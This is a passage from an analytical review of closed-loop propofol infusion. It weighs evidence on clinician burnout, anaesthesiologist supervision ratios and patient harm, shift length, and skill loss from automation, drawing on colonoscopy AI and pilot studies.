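No randomised trial of automated infusion appears to have measured burnout. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) lists only patient outcomes in its summary of the 17 pooled trials, and the main outcomes in Nagata and colleagues' AsisTIVA trial also concern the patient. In an editorial cited by Hureau and colleagues, Kuck and Johnson argue that automation should reduce workload so that anaesthesiologists can concentrate on more important things, but this is an aim that still needs to be tested.

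The usual design of these trials is also poorly suited to studying burnout. The trials assign each patient to automated or manual control for a few hours, and the same anaesthesiologist may care for patients in both groups. Burnout builds up over months, so a trial studying it has to assign clinicians to automated or manual control and follow them for that long.

In 2025, teams at the University of Wisconsin and the University of California, Los Angeles, published randomised trials of AI note-taking software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record. They assigned clinicians to use the software or to work without it for a time. Both teams asked about burnout and reported improvement, though the improvement in Los Angeles was modest. The clinicians knew whether they had the software, so enthusiasm for it may have influenced their answers. The trials also provide little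 evidence about infusions. Compère and colleagues cite research that links computer work to burnout, but physicians often finish their notes at home in the evening, whereas they manage propofol infusions only at work.

### A trial that could settle the question

The first study should be a small trial of perceived workload, because automation is unlikely to reduce burnout if clinicians do not find the work any easier. It could use the method of *Nonintubated spontaneous ventilation versus intubated mechanical ventilation anesthesia for video-assisted thoracic surgery*, which compared two groups of 35 patients having keyhole chest surgery. The anaesthesiologists' median score on a modified NASA workload index was 37 when patients breathed for themselves without a tube and 25 when they were intubated and ventilated. The largest difference was in time pressure, which scored 45 and 20 respectively.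 The surgeons' scores did not differ significantly.

A trial of about this size could therefore detect a difference of 12 points in felt effort. To test automated infusion, each anaesthesiologist should manage some operations with the closed loop and others with TCI and a BIS monitor, in random order, so that differences in temperament don't distort the result. Observers could time every task, including setting up the software and dealing with its alarms, and eye-tracking glasses would show whether attention moved to the patient or elsewhere.

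A simulator would let the team add the same emergency to every session. Tse, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, used one to study a different kind of automation. They randomly assigned 20 anaesthesiologists in Hong Kong to automatic or handwritten records and compared how well each group monitored the simulated patient.

If anaesthesiologists reported less effort with automated infusion, a trial of its effect on burnout would be worth the cost. The trial should randomly assign whole departments, since colleagues who share operating rooms can't easily keep to different methods. Half of the departments would adopt automated infusion immediately and the others a year later. All participants would complete the Maslach burnout questionnaire at the start, after six months and after a year, and the main outcome would be the emotional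 exhaustion score.

Suppose the trial aims to detect a fall of 3 points out of 54. A clinician's score would drop by that much if three of the nine feelings of exhaustion each became one step less frequent, for instance from once a week to a few times a month. If scores have a standard deviation of 12, the number of clinicians needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² / 3² ≈ 251

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Colleagues in the same department tend to have similar scores, so each extra colleague adds less information than a clinician from another department would. With 20 clinicians per department and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' scores, the sample must be larger by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. That makes about 490 clinicians, or 25 departments, in each group. The standard deviation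 and the correlation are assumptions that a pilot study would need to check.

The departments would have to agree to keep supervision ratios and working hours the same for the year. Otherwise, a hospital could use the freed time to open more rooms, and the trial would measure the effects of the new rota as well as those of the software. Managers might resist this. Another group of departments could be free to change staffing, which would show what happens to burnout when hospitals use the technology as they choose.

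The investigators should analyse in-room clinicians and supervising anaesthesiologists separately. They should choose departments that already use propofol infusions for most operations, or the software would run too seldom to affect anyone's workload over a year. They would also need a far higher response rate than the national burnout surveys achieved. Staff records of sick leave and resignations would provide a check that does not depend on survey responses.

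## Hospital records on supervising several operations at once

A hospital that buys automated infusion could give each anaesthesiologist another room to supervise, even if trials of the technology kept supervision ratios fixed. Patients could then lose more from reduced supervision than they gain from steadier dosing. In millions of American operations, one anaesthesiologist already oversees several rooms, so hospital records give some idea of the risk.

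### What the rules allow

In the United States, the main limit comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most people aged 65 and over. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions for payment*, Medicare pays an anaesthesiologist for the "medical direction" of up to four operations at once. For each patient, the anaesthesiologist must:

- examine and evaluate the patient beforehand;
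- prescribe the anaesthetic plan;
- take part in person in the most demanding parts of the plan, including induction and emergence;
- make sure that a qualified person carries out the rest;
- check on the anaesthetic at frequent intervals;
- stay physically present and available for emergencies;
- provide any care the patient needs afterwards.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the anaesthesiologist to confirm in the patient's record their presence at induction and emergence. Automated infusion might make the frequent checks quicker, but it does not change the other duties.

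Under a policy at CHLA, a children's hospital in Los Angeles, an anaesthesiologist directing four patients may briefly leave them for a nearby emergency but ordinarily can't take on another patient. With more than four, doctors should bill under a different category, "medical supervision", according to the insurer Priority Health's *Anesthesia services*. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, describes this category as a lower level of physician involvement. The limit of four is therefore a condition of payment and does not forbid a fifth room.

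The Medicare Carriers Manual, an older handbook for claims processors, sets the anaesthesiologist's fee for directing an operation at 50% of the fee for performing the same anaesthetic alone. An anaesthesiologist who directs two similar operations at once therefore earns as much as one who performs a single operation alone, and one who directs four earns twice as much.

British practice is stricter, and an anaesthetist normally stays with one patient throughout. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' 2016 guidance let a senior anaesthetist supervise at most two rooms, from no more than two minutes away, if an anaesthesia associate (a trained non-physician) stayed with each patient. *Role of perioperative nursing in anesthesia* cites a 2017 resolution by Brazil's medical council that bans anyone from anaesthetising two patients at once, although the article also found hospitals with too few anaesthesiologists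 for their rooms. American hospitals therefore have more freedom than British or Brazilian ones to use saved time to supervise extra rooms.

### Complications at different supervision ratios

Burns and colleagues investigated whether patients fare worse when their anaesthesiologist covers more operating rooms at once in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022). They analysed the records of 578,815 adults who had major inpatient surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* reports that the team excluded operations in which the anaesthesiologist gave the anaesthetic personally. The study therefore compares busier supervisors with less busy ones, and cannot show whether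 patients do better when an anaesthesiologist stays with them throughout the operation.

The number of rooms an anaesthesiologist covers changes during the day as operations start and finish. Burns's team used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate a time-weighted average for each operation. For example, if an operation lasts three hours and its anaesthesiologist covers two rooms for the first hour and three rooms for the remaining two hours, the average is (2 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 3 = 2.67, so the operation belongs in the group with two to three rooms.

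The team then used propensity-score matching to make the groups comparable. They used recorded characteristics of the patient, operation and hospital to estimate how likely each patient was to be in a particular group, then compared patients with similar estimates. The main outcome was death within 30 days or a major cardiac, respiratory, gastrointestinal, urinary, bleeding or infectious complication.

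| Average number of rooms | Patients | Death or major complication | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Extra patients harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Comparison group | – |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) | 1 in 526 |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) | 1 in 145 |

The last column is the reciprocal of the difference in risk. For example, 5.75% minus 5.06% is 0.69 percentage points, or one extra patient in 145. The confidence interval for that group runs from 1 in 230 to 1 in 100. For patients whose anaesthesiologist covered two to three rooms, it runs from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 260, so the added risk from a third room could be trivial.

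Sachin Kheterpal, one of the investigators, said in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that addressing the cause could reduce harm for "hundreds of thousands of patients". That seems too high. With a difference in risk of 0.69 percentage points, even 100,000 preventable cases of harm would require 14.5 million patients whose anaesthesiologists covered three to four rooms. Kheterpal estimates that "millions" of patients have anaesthesiologists who cover more than two.

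Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, and these could distort the result in either direction. Kheterpal said anaesthesiologists think four rooms "should be reserved for situations where we think it's safe". If schedulers follow that advice using knowledge of the patients that isn't in the records, the true harm is larger than the study found. But anaesthesiologists may also cover more rooms when the whole hospital is short of staff. Complications caused by a shortage of ward nurses would then look like an effect of anaesthetic supervision.

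The data on complications came from discharge diagnosis codes, which hospitals also use for billing. Coders can mistake an illness the patient already had for a complication of surgery, or miss a complication. Errors that are equally common in every group would mostly make a real difference harder to detect. But if hospitals with higher supervision ratios code more thoroughly, their patients would appear to have more complications. American hospitals also adopted a new coding system in October 2015, so the effects of a rise in supervision ratios over the same years could be confused with those of the coding change.

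A small bias of this kind could account for the whole difference of 0.19 points at two to three rooms. The difference at three to four rooms is harder to explain this way, because it is more than three times as large and because the risk rises at each step, as expected if supervision matters.

No later study seems to have replicated this result. An older, related study, *Anesthesiologist direction and patient outcomes* (Silber, Kennedy and colleagues, 2000), compared Medicare patients according to whether an anaesthesiologist had directed their care. Complications were equally common in both groups, but without an anaesthesiologist's direction there were 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 patients, and patients who developed complications were more likely to die of them. This suggests that anaesthesiologists do more to rescue patients who develop complications than to prevent complications, although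 the two groups may have differed in ways the records did not show. Burns's main outcome counts a complication whether or not the patient survives it, so it could miss part of such a benefit.

### When two rooms need the same anaesthesiologist

Supervising more rooms could harm patients if two rooms need the anaesthesiologist at the same time. *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) estimated how often such conflicts would occur, using a year of records from 24 operating rooms at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia.

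The researchers first defined the "critical portions" of an anaesthetic, when the anaesthesiologist should be present. Induction counted from the patient's arrival in the operating room until three minutes after the breathing tube went in. Emergence counted for three minutes after the tube came out. The list also included nerve blocks, placing certain lines, turning a patient over, and dangerous readings such as an oxygen saturation below 90% for two minutes.

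For each of 202 workdays, Epstein and Dexter compared the number of critical portions under way with the number of anaesthesiologists there would have been at different supervision ratios. They recorded a "supervision lapse" if there would have been too few anaesthesiologists for at least five minutes.

| Rooms per anaesthesiologist | Days with a lapse | Days with a lapse after 8 am | The same, if staff also need cover for breaks |
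| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 62% |

The difference between the first two columns of percentages comes from the start of the day. Demand for anaesthesiologists peaked at about 7:30 am, when many rooms began their first operation. On at least 96% of days, the largest number of simultaneous critical portions occurred by 8 am.

The word "lapse" angered the American Society of Anesthesiologists. In a letter to the journal, Abouleish and Stead, writing for one of its committees, called the events potential "overlaps" and objected that Epstein and Dexter had not studied what actually happened. In practice, an operation may wait until an anaesthesiologist is free, and a nurse anaesthetist can start treatment after a phone call. They also considered the definitions of critical portions too broad. Four of the society's officers, including Cole, who now advocates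 closed-loop infusion, wrote a second letter. They distinguished between a delayed induction, which inconveniences the surgeon, and two emergencies at once, which endanger patients.

In figures Epstein and Dexter had published, dangerous readings made up only about 15% of critical minutes, so most overlaps would have meant waiting rather than danger. In other respects their method probably understated the problem. They assumed that any free anaesthesiologist could step into any room and be as useful as the one who knew the patient, and they did not count many lesser problems that would prompt a call for help. The study is a good guide to how often operations would have to wait, but not to how often patients would come to harm.

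A short calculation shows how quickly overlaps increase with each extra room. Suppose that one anaesthesiologist has no colleagues to help, that each room needs this person 20% of the time, and that the rooms' needs are independent. With n rooms, the chance that none needs the anaesthesiologist is 0.8ⁿ, and the chance that exactly one does is n × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more do:

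- two rooms: 1 − 0.64 − 0.32 = 4%;
- three rooms: 1 − 0.512 − 0.384 = 10%;
- four rooms: 1 − 0.4096 − 0.4096 = 18%.

Over an eight-hour day, these shares amount to 19, 50 and 87 minutes. Doubling the number of rooms from two to four makes overlaps more than four times as common.

Automating maintenance would barely change this, because most of the need for the anaesthesiologist comes from induction, emergence and manual procedures. In Philadelphia, dangerous readings outside those periods made up about 14% of critical minutes. In the example, they account for 2.8 of the 20 percentage points. A closed-loop system might prevent some episodes of low blood pressure, but it would do little for a blocked airway. The table shows the effect of preventing half of the dangerous readings, which is a generous assumption, or all of them.

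| Rooms | Overlap without automation | Half of dangerous readings prevented | All prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 18.1% | 16.0% | 13.9% |

Four rooms with automation have more overlap than three rooms without it, even in a best case that is impossible to achieve. On these assumptions, the software does not make supervising four rooms as safe as supervising three without it.

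The example also understates the problem in the morning, because rooms that start together tend to need the anaesthesiologist at the same time. In Philadelphia, an average of 22.2 minutes, or 37% of an hour, passed between a patient's arrival in the room for a first operation and the moment the surgical team could begin preparing the skin. If four first operations each needed the anaesthesiologist at random times for 37% of the same hour, two or more would need help at once 47% of the time. If all four patients arrived at 7:30 and the anaesthesiologist gave each the full 22 minutes in turn, the last would wait 67 minutes.

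The wait would be shorter if the anaesthesiologist could leave once the breathing tube was safely in place, as the society's officers argued. Hospitals can also stagger the first operations or bring in more anaesthesiologists for the first hour, as Epstein and Dexter propose. Either would help more with the morning peak than software that takes over giving the drugs once the patient is asleep.

### More attention or more rooms

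Advocates of automation expect clinicians to spend the time it saves on their patients. In a supervised room, the nurse anaesthetist could do so, but the anaesthesiologist gains much less time. In the example above, preventing half of the dangerous readings in three rooms would save the anaesthesiologist about 20 minutes in an eight-hour day, and preventing all of them would save 40. A fourth room would then need 83 to 89 minutes of the anaesthesiologist's presence, so automation would free at most about half of the time that room requires.

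A hospital might assign each anaesthesiologist another room even if the software frees little time, because it would still need fewer staff. A suite of 24 rooms needs 12 anaesthesiologists if each covers two rooms, eight if each covers three and six if each covers four. Epstein and Dexter wrote in 2012 that many anaesthesia groups already saw an incentive to cover more rooms, and the shortage of anaesthesiologists has since strengthened that incentive. A manager who believes that a machine is keeping the patient stable may find a higher supervision ratio easier to justify.

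When each anaesthesiologist covers three rooms, a department needs additional nurse anaesthetists to relieve colleagues for lunch, as the rise from 14% to 62% of days shows. Epstein and Dexter concluded that this expense offsets some of the financial benefit of moving from two rooms to three.

Hospitals were looking for ways to use anaesthesiologists' quieter periods before automated infusion became an option. *Feasibility of Anesthesiologists Giving Nurse Anesthetists 30-Minute Lunch Breaks* (Titler and Dexter, 2022) describes a department whose managers wanted to know how often supervising anaesthesiologists could cover nurses' breaks, so that the department could schedule fewer extra nurses. The study used records of 95,146 operations to predict when two or three neighbouring rooms would all be in the middle of surgery. Automated infusion would save work during these same periods. An anaesthesiologist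 who spends them covering breaks gives one patient full attention but is less available to the others.

The figures from Burns and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much automation would have to help patients to offset the risk of supervising extra rooms. If the differences they found are causal, supervising three to four rooms instead of one to two raises the risk of death or a major complication from 5.06% to 5.75%. Automation would have to cut the higher figure by 12% to leave patients no worse off. That is a lot to expect from steadier dosing, since the outcome includes infections and bleeding, and the randomised trials have not shown a reduction in major complications. For two to three rooms, a cut of less than 4% would be enough, which is more plausible, but existing trials are far too small to detect it.

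The argument for having each anaesthesiologist supervise more rooms is that hospitals can perform more operations. Kheterpal weighs the possible harm against "potential cost savings and access to care", and a patient whose operation would otherwise be cancelled might accept an extra risk of 1 in 145. This argument holds only if a shortage of anaesthesiologists is what limits the number of operations. If the hospital would perform the same operations anyway, just with fewer anaesthesiologists, it saves money by exposing patients to the extra risk.

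No hospital seems to have published its supervision ratios before and after adopting automated infusion. The sign-in method that Burns's team used would make the comparison easy. But Dexter, Abouleish and colleagues argue in *The anesthetizing sites supervised to anesthesiologist ratio is an invalid surrogate* that the ratio does not measure an academic department's productivity unless one also considers the managers' decisions behind it. For instance, a department that opens several lightly used rooms on the same morning raises its ratio without treating many more patients.

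A better study would therefore also record the number of operations, the delays to first operations and how long an anaesthesiologist takes to arrive when the in-room clinician calls. Faster responses, with no change in the number of operations each anaesthesiologist supervises at once, would support the idea that patients receive more attention. If that number rose and delays grew longer, it would show that the hospital had used more than the saved time to run extra rooms.

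### Shorter shifts as an alternative

A department could also use any saved time to send anaesthesiologists home earlier. This would probably reduce burnout more than using the time to cover an extra operating room, and it might protect patients if tired anaesthesiologists make more mistakes. Dixit and colleagues tested whether long work periods harm patients in a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, which ReachMD's *Extended Anesthesiologist Work Periods and Postoperative Outcomes* (2026) summarises. They examined 1,648,720 operations at 36 American institutions between 2010 and 2020. In 11,556 of these, or 0.7%, the anaesthesiologist had worked continuously in operating rooms for at least 16 hours when the operation began.

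The team compared each anaesthesiologist's results during these long work periods with their own results at other times, so differences in skill between anaesthesiologists could not explain the findings. They adjusted for the patient's health, the type of surgery, whether it was an emergency and its starting hour. The main outcome, death in hospital or a major complication, occurred in 12.1% of operations during long work periods and 12.0% at other times, a difference of 0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.5).

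Deaths alone were more common during long work periods, at 1.3% compared with 1.0%. The difference of 0.3 percentage points (0.1 to 0.5) is one extra death in about 330 operations, or roughly 35 among the 11,556. This would be serious if fatigue caused it, but death was one of eight secondary outcomes, and testing that many makes a false positive more likely. The P value was 0.009, above the significance threshold of 0.006 set by the usual correction for eight tests.

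The results for other thresholds do not fit a simple fatigue explanation either. When the team counted work periods of 12 hours or more, the risk of the main outcome was 1.1 points higher (0.8 to 1.5). With a threshold of 20 hours, there was no difference. If fatigue were the cause, the harm should increase with hours worked, although so few operations begin after 20 hours that an effect would be hard to detect. Patients who need surgery late in the day may also be sicker in ways the adjustments missed. The team could not count work outside the operating room, so some anaesthesiologists in the comparison group may have been just as tired.

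ReachMD also reports that the results did not differ significantly when a trainee, nurse anaesthetist or anaesthesia assistant took part, so having a second clinician did not clearly protect patients from any risk there was. Software that holds the BIS steady might help a tired anaesthesiologist at night, but the study did not examine whether poor dosing caused any of the harm.

Shorter shifts can also mean that one anaesthesiologist hands a patient over to another during surgery. The University of Michigan (2018) describes a Canadian study by Philip Jones and others in which 44% of patients died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days after such a handover, compared with 29% of those who kept the same anaesthesiologist. Statistical adjustment reduced the gap from 15 percentage points to about 7, or one extra patient in 15. Even the adjusted figure may overstate the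 effect of handovers, because they are more likely in long operations, which tend to be riskier. A department that wants shorter shifts can avoid most of this risk by changing anaesthesiologists between operations.

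## Studies of skill loss and over-reliance

Whether a hospital uses automated infusion to cover more rooms or to shorten shifts, someone has to take over when the system fails. Automation could leave that person less able to do so in three ways:

- An expert loses the skill of adjusting doses through lack of practice.
- A trainee never gains the skill, because software adjusted the doses throughout training.
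- A competent clinician does not notice that the machine is wrong.

Deskilling includes both an expert's loss of skill and a trainee's failure to acquire it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from a European medical society, calls the trainee's problem "never-skilling". Over-reliance is a failure to notice the machine's errors, and it can affect even someone with perfect manual skill. A review, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, distinguishes errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) from errors of omission (failing to act because the machine gives no warning). Omission is the main danger with closed-loop infusion, because the software changes the dose without requiring approval.

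### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) set out the classic argument about these risks, drawing on factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator must then watch the machine and take over in abnormal conditions. Those conditions demand more skill than routine control, but the operator loses practice because the machine now handles the routine control.

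An experienced operator brings an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Without practice, operators lose their sense of the size and timing of adjustments, so a former expert may control the process like a beginner. They also find it harder to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own misjudgement. An anaesthesiologist out of practice with propofol could overshoot like a controller with its gains set too high.

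Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An anaesthesiologist called in from another room does not have that time. The in-room clinician has been there throughout but may not have been paying attention. According to vigilance research cited by Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Maintenance in the San Diego operations described earlier lasted 92 minutes on average.

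Automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it. Suppose that propofol is a patient's only drug, the BIS is 50, and half of the propofol starts leaking outside the vein. At a fixed pump rate, the concentration in the brain would eventually halve. With an awake BIS of 100 and a curve steepness γ of 2, the BIS equation gives 100 / (1 + 0.5²) = 80, which should alarm anyone watching. A closed loop would double the pump rate and keep the BIS near 50, so the only sign on the equipment would be the higher infusion rate.

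Bainbridge also describes watching a machine without being able to take over from it as one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible". If that applies to anaesthesia, automation could worsen burnout. But she also cites a preliminary study in which operators of highly controllable processes had less stress, whether the control was manual or automatic. She argues from other people's research, so her predictions still need testing in anaesthesia.

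### Direct evidence from anaesthesia

No published simulator study appears to have measured how quickly anaesthesiologists notice that a closed-loop controller has failed, or how well they then adjust the doses by hand. The closed-loop trials described above did not test trainees' manual dosing afterwards either.

The closest experiment is a Hong Kong trial by Tse and colleagues that compared automatic with handwritten records. In it, 20 anaesthesiologists each managed a simulated leg amputation for 45 minutes, with bleeding and other problems partway through. Those with automatic records rated their workload lower (34.2 against 46.7 out of 100). To test vigilance, the team played the sound of suction tubing six times, and both groups detected an average of 56.7% of the sounds.

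The team concludes that automation reduced workload "without compromising vigilance", which is too strong a claim for such a small trial. Individual scores varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 30 percentage points in either direction. A test of whether the anaesthesiologists understood the patient's condition had only a 13% chance of detecting the difference the team was looking for. Residents at the hospital normally used automatic records, so handwriting may have felt harder because it was unfamiliar. The record system worked properly throughout, so the trial could not show whether people would notice if it failed.

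*Clinical triggers and vital signs influencing crisis acknowledgment*, another simulation study, reports that anaesthesiologists who were treating the patient and those who only watched recognised a crisis at similar thresholds. This is mildly reassuring about people who supervise a machine, although participants in a crisis simulation expect something to go wrong. Many participants acknowledged the crisis only when mean blood pressure had fallen below 65 mmHg or the patient had deteriorated significantly.

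In a San Diego test, reading did not slow clinicians' responses to a warning light. The result is of little use for judging over-reliance on automated infusion, because the clinicians who read were still responsible for adjusting the drugs.

Researchers could use logs from real infusion pumps to measure how long staff take to notice some faults. Waterson and Bedner (2019), in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*, used pump data from critical care to study how long infusions of short-acting drugs stayed interrupted. Pump logs can't show how long staff take to notice a fault the pump doesn't detect, such as a line leaking outside the vein.

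A simulator study could test whether clinicians are less likely to notice a failure when they use a closed loop. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to a closed loop or to manual control, let the session run without incident for more than half an hour, and then start a leak. If 90% of clinicians with manual control and 60% of those with a closed loop noticed the leak within five minutes, a trial with 32 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each clinician should face only one failure, because anyone who has just experienced one will be watching for the next.

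### Colonoscopists working without AI

Better evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera. AI software marks possible polyps on the screen, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. Three studies have examined how well endoscopists detect growths without the software after a period of using it:

- Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unassisted procedures in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI. In the later period, the date determined whether the AI was on or off.
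- Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal.
- Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy units. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

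| Study | Endoscopists | Procedures analysed | Detection without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | 1,443 unassisted | Adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before AI and 22.4% afterwards |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 5,013, with and without AI | Polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% before and 27.2% afterwards (experienced); 31.9% and 36.3% (inexperienced) |
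| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no novices | 4,712, half with AI | No decline over three years |

In the Polish study, which has attracted the most attention, adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall occurred at all four centres and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Men have more adenomas, so the higher proportion of men among the later patients should have raised detection.

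Other changes could explain some of the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the later period, up from 795. Doctors may have worked faster, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection of the bowel took. Detection with AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than before AI was introduced, although that gap could be due to chance. A faster pace or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

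The fall was also uneven across endoscopists. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total shortfall. The 14 men's rate dropped by 2.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Results in small subgroups often vary widely, but this pattern makes a general effect of AI less certain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

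Critics also questioned what the drop means. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that it reflects "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a delegated task less and turn their attention to other tasks. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish team did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else. In its reply, the team calls its work "hypothesis-generating".

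The Norwegian study found no significant change in either group after the AI's removal. For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), a range that includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%. The results could hide a loss among the inexperienced endoscopists, who worked without AI again about 17 months after the first phase and would normally have improved in that time. Three of these seven also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

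Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. This would fit a lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of skill. Doctors used to prompts might search less carefully on a day without them, but search carefully again once the prompts stop for good.

The Japanese results are also reassuring, although the team included developers of the AI. An editorial about them, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, wrongly describes the Polish drop as greatest among the less experienced, when all 19 endoscopists in the Polish study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on skill retention, which makes the case for deskilling look less contested than it is.

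None of these studies shows what happens to a doctor who learns with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. The paper's priority for future research is how these doctors later perform without AI.

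### Airline pilots flying by hand

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than anaesthesiologists have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even though few of them practised without automated guidance.

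The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing.

The team also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings. The pilots remarked on a problem in 47 of 48 cases, but often did not investigate it. When one altimeter gave a false reading, only 69% checked the others, and 75% deviated from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning.

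The experimenters asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking. With the navigation computer, 20% of the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Because there were only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues also had no comparison group of pilots with little experience of automation, so they could not show that automation caused the errors.

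Manual flying skills can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. But long-haul pilots also land less often, because they make only a few flights a month, so their heavy reliance on automation may not be the only cause. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reports that 30 airline pilots performed basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Without earlier tests of the same pilots, we cannot tell how much skill they had lost.

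### How far these findings apply to drug dosing

Adjusting an infusion takes almost no manual dexterity. The difficult part is judging whether a reading is real, predicting the delayed effect of a dose and remembering what the patient has already received. These tasks resemble the navigation and fault-finding that the pilots in Casner's study did badly, so the pilots' fairly well-preserved handling of the controls gives little reassurance about anaesthesiologists' skills.

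Colonoscopy is a weaker comparison because an endoscopist who misses an adenoma may never find out. An anaesthesiologist who gives too little propofol usually sees the BIS rise within minutes and can correct the dose. This feedback should make dosing easier to relearn, but it helps less when the BIS is wrong or the controller has masked a fault.

Many clinicians would also keep some manual practice by adjusting doses for patients whom the software excludes or by controlling the depth of inhaled anaesthesia. However, if a hospital automated every propofol anaesthetic that the AsisTIVA restrictions permit, trainees would practise manual infusion mainly on the sickest patients and those having heart surgery, without first learning on easier cases.

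An anaesthesiologist who supervises a nurse anaesthetist may already be out of practice. If automation also erodes the nurse's skill, both may be unprepared when the controller fails.

### Replies to the concern

Anaesthesiologists have already delegated the arithmetic of infusion to TCI, and few would want to return to doing it themselves. But TCI left clinicians to decide when a patient needed more or less of a drug, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what would happen if those decisions were delegated too. Losing skill at the arithmetic may also cause problems when TCI is unavailable. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* cites a British audit that linked cases of awareness to low, fixed-rate propofol infusions. The audit does not show whether the clinicians had lost a skill or never had it.

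Advocates also argue that automation frees attention for rarer problems. A newsletter article, *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration*, makes this argument for a machine that controls anaesthetic vapour. HospiMedica's *Advanced AI Systems Could Assist Anesthesiologists in Operating Room* quotes a developer who expects "near continuous vigilance" over the patient. This is reasonable, since an anaesthesiologist who is not adjusting propofol can look for bleeding. But Casner's pilots spent some of their freed attention on unrelated thoughts, and the lower workload in Hong Kong did not measurably improve vigilance.

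Automation might even help trainees learn. A screen that shows the predicted drug concentration beside the BIS lets a trainee see the delay between a dose and its effect. The Japanese endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in procedures without AI, which fits the idea that experts can learn from software. However, the Norwegian trainees showed no clear lasting gain, and Bainbridge argues that people learn to control a process by acting on it and seeing the results. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing whether trainees still perform well when the guidance is removed. For propofol, trainees could predict the next dose before seeing the controller's choice, then manage a simulated patient by hand.

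### Possible remedies

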